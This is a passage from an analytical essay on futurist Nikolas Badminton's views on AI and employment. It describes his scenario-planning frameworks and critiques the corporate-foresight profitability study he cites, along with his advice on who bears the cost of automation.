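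Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related comparison using data from inside AI companies. He looks at the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from comparing different kinds of task, but it is large enough to justify caution about converting benchmark results into numbers of jobs.

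Even if a model could do a job well, it would not necessarily replace the worker, because firms first have to find a use for it. In a Banque de France survey of firms with at least 20 employees, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% were using generative AI at the start of 2026, some of them only as an experiment. Of the users, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains. For 38% of firms, the main obstacle to using generative AI more was a lack of use cases.

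The effect on jobs also depends on how much more customers buy. If a software company employs ten programmers and AI lets each of them do twice as much, it needs only five to sell the same amount of software. But if lower prices lead customers to order three times as much, it needs fifteen. Wyonch and Badminton rely on this growth in demand when they expect higher productivity to support employment.

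However, the company hires more programmers only while people still do part of the work, and this limit is the best argument for Hinton's forecast. If AI could do all the work reliably and for less than a salary, the company would meet tripled demand by renting more computers. Badminton's forecast therefore holds only if machines remain unable to do some valuable part of most jobs, or if customers continue to prefer a person. The poor results on judgement suggest that such a part still exists in AI research, which companies are trying hard to automate.

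Rising time horizons alone cannot show whether that part is shrinking, but two other results would help. If people began to rate models' open-ended work as highly as an expert's, Badminton's remark about intelligence would be hard to defend. If firms that use AI intensively began to employ fewer people of all ages than similar firms, while producing as much or more, that would be strong evidence that the new capability was replacing workers faster than demand was creating work for them. As of October 2026, firms in France that used AI intensively had not done this.

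## How he tells employers and workers to prepare

Badminton wants organisations to rehearse several futures, good and bad, and to change their current plans accordingly. They can do this without knowing how many jobs AI will remove. His methods range from a five-minute exercise to a half-day workshop for executives. His advice to individual workers is mostly about skills.

### The Positive Dystopia Canvas

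The Canvas, which he also calls the positive-dystopian framework, takes a team through the same evidence twice. The team assumes first that the people in charge will behave well, and then that they will behave badly. Bremer, in *Foresight*, a consultant's summary of *Facing Our Futures*, gives the phases in roughly this order:

1. Choose the issue, such as how the company will produce its reports in the 2030s.
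2. Write principles in opposed pairs. In one of Badminton's pairs, the good version is to design around human needs, and the bad version is to design around what the technology can do, with human needs "secondary and inconvenient".
3. Scan for signals, and note the good and bad effects of each.
4. Group the signals into trends.
5. Write scenarios for the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s.
6. Turn the scenarios into stories, and use them to revise the company's strategy.

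The opposed principles matter most. If the trend is software that writes reports, a company following the good principle asks which decisions its managers find hard and gives its analysts software that helps with those. A company following the bad one automates everything the software can handle, then discovers that the analysts were also catching errors. Both stories start from the same trend, so they differ because of choices that managers can still make. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, Badminton tells writers to make the bad outcomes even worse, especially for the people least able to respond.

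In his consulting, he also uses backcasting, which means imagining a future and working back to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it. For instance, a team that imagined 2035 without junior analysts would work back to the year the company stopped recruiting them.

Reviewers liked the idea more than the method. Publishers Weekly, which counted ten steps, called the framework "too complicated to be useful" and could not see how the "what if" statements in step seven differed from the hypotheses in step one. *Back to the Future*, a 2023 review in TD Magazine, found the basic principle sound but said Badminton had not shown that foresight is worth the effort. Badminton has admitted that the framework is complicated to read about, though he finds it easy to draw on a whiteboard.

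### The Hopeful Futures Framework

His newer method repeats a cycle of three stages, which Page Two, the publisher of Badminton's *The Hope Engineer's Playbook*, calls Explore, Empower and Execute. An essay by Badminton (2025) explains the ideas behind them, which he takes from the American psychologist Charles R. Snyder. Snyder described hope as having a goal, being able to think of several routes to it ("pathways") and having the motivation to follow them ("agency"). When one route fails, hopeful people look for another, while less hopeful people fixate on the obstacle.

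Badminton does not match Snyder's terms to the three stages in the essay, but Explore would probably cover signals, scenarios and the choice of an ambitious goal. Empower would mean giving staff the motivation and authority to find routes to that goal, and Execute would mean following those routes and using what the team learns to begin again.

Snyder's theory applies better to a person pursuing her own goal than to an employee whose company is automating her job. Executives usually choose the company's goal and control the routes to it. An analyst may think of four ways to move into a better job there, but she can't move unless at least one of them leads to a vacancy.

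In July 2026 Badminton described the new book as wildly optimistic, with no darkness in its thinking, although he said his work still acknowledges challenges. The older Canvas looks like the better tool for planning around job losses, because a team can't complete it without writing out the bad scenario.

### Five minutes on a spreadsheet

Badminton's shortest exercise, "5 Minutes to Future", still includes negative outcomes. The user picks a signal, lists three positives and three negatives, and considers how it would affect the world, the industry and daily tasks. As an optional last step, the user names one thing to start doing and one to stop.

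The table applies the exercise to an imaginary team of six analysts at a retail chain. The example is not from Badminton's work, but the team's spreadsheet reporting is the kind of task he hopes machines will take over.

| Step | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Signal | In a trial, software collected the weekly sales figures and drafted the commentary in ten minutes. We take two days. |
| Three positives | Managers get the report on Monday instead of Wednesday. Nobody mistypes a figure. We have time to find out why sales fell. |
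| Three negatives | A wrong figure could reach managers before anyone notices. Trainees lose the routine work that taught them what the figures mean. The company may want fewer analysts. |
| The world | Local graduates find fewer first jobs in offices. |
| The industry | Our competitors get fast reports too, so speed stops being an advantage. |
| Our tasks | We copy less, check more and spend more time explaining results to store managers. |
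| Start | Each week, a trainee and an experienced analyst rebuild three figures from the original records and log any errors. |
| Stop | We no longer copy the figures into a second report that few managers open. |

In five minutes, the team has found a risk it can manage, a change in its tasks and some training needs, such as querying the sales database and testing the software's output. It has also noticed the problem of trainees, which matters because employment has so far fallen most clearly among beginners.

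The team cannot use the exercise to estimate how likely redundancies are, or how many there would be. If reporting takes 60% of the six analysts' hours, the software could free the equivalent of 3.6 full-time jobs. The chain can keep all six people if it has that much other analysis worth paying for, but it could manage with three if it has none. The exercise doesn't measure the value of the extra analysis or show what management intends. Its layout can also mislead, because three positives and three negatives look balanced even when one of the negatives is job loss.

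Badminton wants people to do this every day. He points out that 500 employees doing it five times a week would produce 2,500 thoughts, but a company would still need somebody to read them and the authority to act on the good ones.

### Skills

In the webinar that American Express reported, he said Canada's digital readiness had been slipping for years and that the pandemic had tested the country's technical skills. He wanted more investment in those skills and more young people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The "bionic businesses" he recommended would need such people to handle their data. He also wanted companies to experiment more, and called failure "a new mantra".

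Getting a technical education was conventional advice in 2021, and it may still be right over a whole career. But some students who followed it will have graduated into programming and other occupations where firms have since cut back on hiring beginners.

His later advice is more about personal qualities than formal qualifications. In Flux Trends' *Scenarios as stories that change the world with Nikolas Badminton (Ep. 6)* (2025), he said that futures work strengthens employees' imagination, anticipation and empathy, and that there is "literally no counter-argument", since no executive would want staff to imagine less. But an executive can value imagination and still object to the time this work takes, thinking that retail analysts would gain more from an afternoon learning to query a database.

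Badminton also stresses agency, which in his essay mostly means motivating and empowering teams to pursue the pathways to the organisation's goals. This may give employees a worthwhile say over how to reach a goal without giving them any say over whether the company automates their work.

His most practical recent advice is for employers. In July 2026 he said that AI was "a transformation project" that could take five or ten years to do properly. He cited an unnamed study in which the people who gained most from AI tools used them for only 7% to 10% of their working time. If that is right, a company that orders its staff to use AI for everything is making a mistake. However, people who use AI sparingly may be better at choosing the tasks it suits.

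### Does foresight pay?

Badminton's main evidence that this preparation is worthwhile is an unsourced claim on his keynote page of 33% higher profitability and 200% higher growth. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, he credits the figures to Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*. His wording there closely matches Schrøder (2018), *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, a news release from Aarhus University, where Rohrbeck worked.

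In late 2008 the researchers invited 467 European multinationals to a survey, and 83 gave usable answers. Managers answered 35 questions about how their company looked for changes, interpreted them and tried out responses. Ten more measured how complex and volatile the company's business was, and therefore how much foresight it needed. The researchers called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its need, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if they fell short, and "neurotic" if they exceeded it. Only 36% were vigilant.

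They then looked up how the companies were doing in 2015. Profitability averaged 16% among the vigilant companies, a third higher than the average of 12%, which gives the 33%. The growth figure measures market value, not sales or staff, and covers only the 42 publicly traded companies. The vigilant ones grew by 75% over seven years, 200% more than the 25% for the whole group. That is about 8% a year against 3%.

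Rohrbeck and Kum checked whether the successful companies were already better prepared, and found that in 2008 the best performers were less well prepared than the worst. This favours the study but raises another problem. Companies doing unusually badly tend to recover somewhat, while those at the top of their industry can only stay there or fall. If more of the vigilant companies started near the bottom, some would have climbed anyway, particularly after a year as unusual as 2008.

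The samples are also small. If the share of vigilant companies was about the same among the 42 listed ones, the 75% is an average of roughly fifteen companies, and one or two sharp rises in share price could change it a lot. The researchers treated any gap of more than 15% as significant, a rule of thumb that does not rule out chance. They looked for causes by examining individual companies, but chose ones that had already followed the pattern they predicted. The study makes it plausible that foresight helps, but does not show that it caused the extra profit.

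Badminton sells foresight, and his site also carries a warning that organisations without it can face performance "discounts" of 37% to 108%. But in slides by Rohrbeck (2018), the 108% figure is for "neurotic" companies, which did more foresight than they needed, not less. Their market value fell by an average of 6%, the worst result of any group.

The researchers did not measure employment or pay, and the retail chain in the illustration could raise its profit by dismissing half its analysts.

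### Who pays for adapting

The main objection to preparing people through skills and mindset is that it leaves workers to deal with losing their jobs on their own. If the chain cuts its six analysts to three, training affects which three stay, but it doesn't create a fourth post. The company keeps the savings, while the analysts who lose their jobs may have to pay for a course, live without a salary while they take it and accept the risk that the new occupation is also shrinking.

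Badminton's best reply to this objection is that he mostly tells employers to change, and to change early. He has described systems he used to install in call centres, which showed staff what a customer had last bought and suggested what to offer next. He thinks replacing those staff with a language model brings a short-term gain but does lasting damage to customers' trust. He also admires the head of a cheese producer who makes every production manager write a seven-year plan. A company that saw automation coming that far ahead could retrain its analysts while still paying them, which would answer much of the objection.

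But nothing obliges a company to do so. Badminton conceded in 2023 that an organisation could adopt his framework's dystopian principles as its own, and said he hoped that anyone who tried it would think again. His sessions have mostly been for senior executives, so the people whose jobs are at stake may not be there to argue. He told Flux Trends, however, that in 2017 he wrote five stories about the future of Vancouver's airport for a public consultation, and that demand raised the number of sessions from about six to sixteen or seventeen. An employer could present scenarios about automation to its staff in the same way.

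Public policy could also share the cost. He has shown some interest in government action, and in the American Express webinar he praised Denmark for sending an ambassador to Silicon Valley to keep up with technology companies. According to Bremer, the good future in Badminton's first book includes a smaller wealth gap. But he does not propose income support, wage insurance or a right to paid retraining in the webinar, his summary of that book, the 2025 essay or the interviews with Flux Trends and Gulf News. He may have done so in one of his hundreds of talks, but it is not a regular part of his advice.

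The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has a similar gap. It builds four scenarios for 2030 from two uncertainties, how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it. If AI advances fast, the result is "Supercharged Progress" with a ready workforce and "The Age of Displacement" with an unready one. If it advances more slowly, the result is a "Co-Pilot Economy" with a ready workforce and "Stalled Progress" with an unready one. The bad future in Badminton's Canvas comes mainly from greedy or short-sighted leaders, whereas in the Forum's scenarios it comes from AI advancing faster than people's skills. An employer could usefully combine the two by asking what a well-run and a badly run company would each do in an Age of Displacement.

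The Forum has no separate scenario in which AI advances quickly, workers have trained for it and there still aren't enough jobs. Hinton expects something close to this, and if it happened, income support would matter more to the retail analysts than another course.
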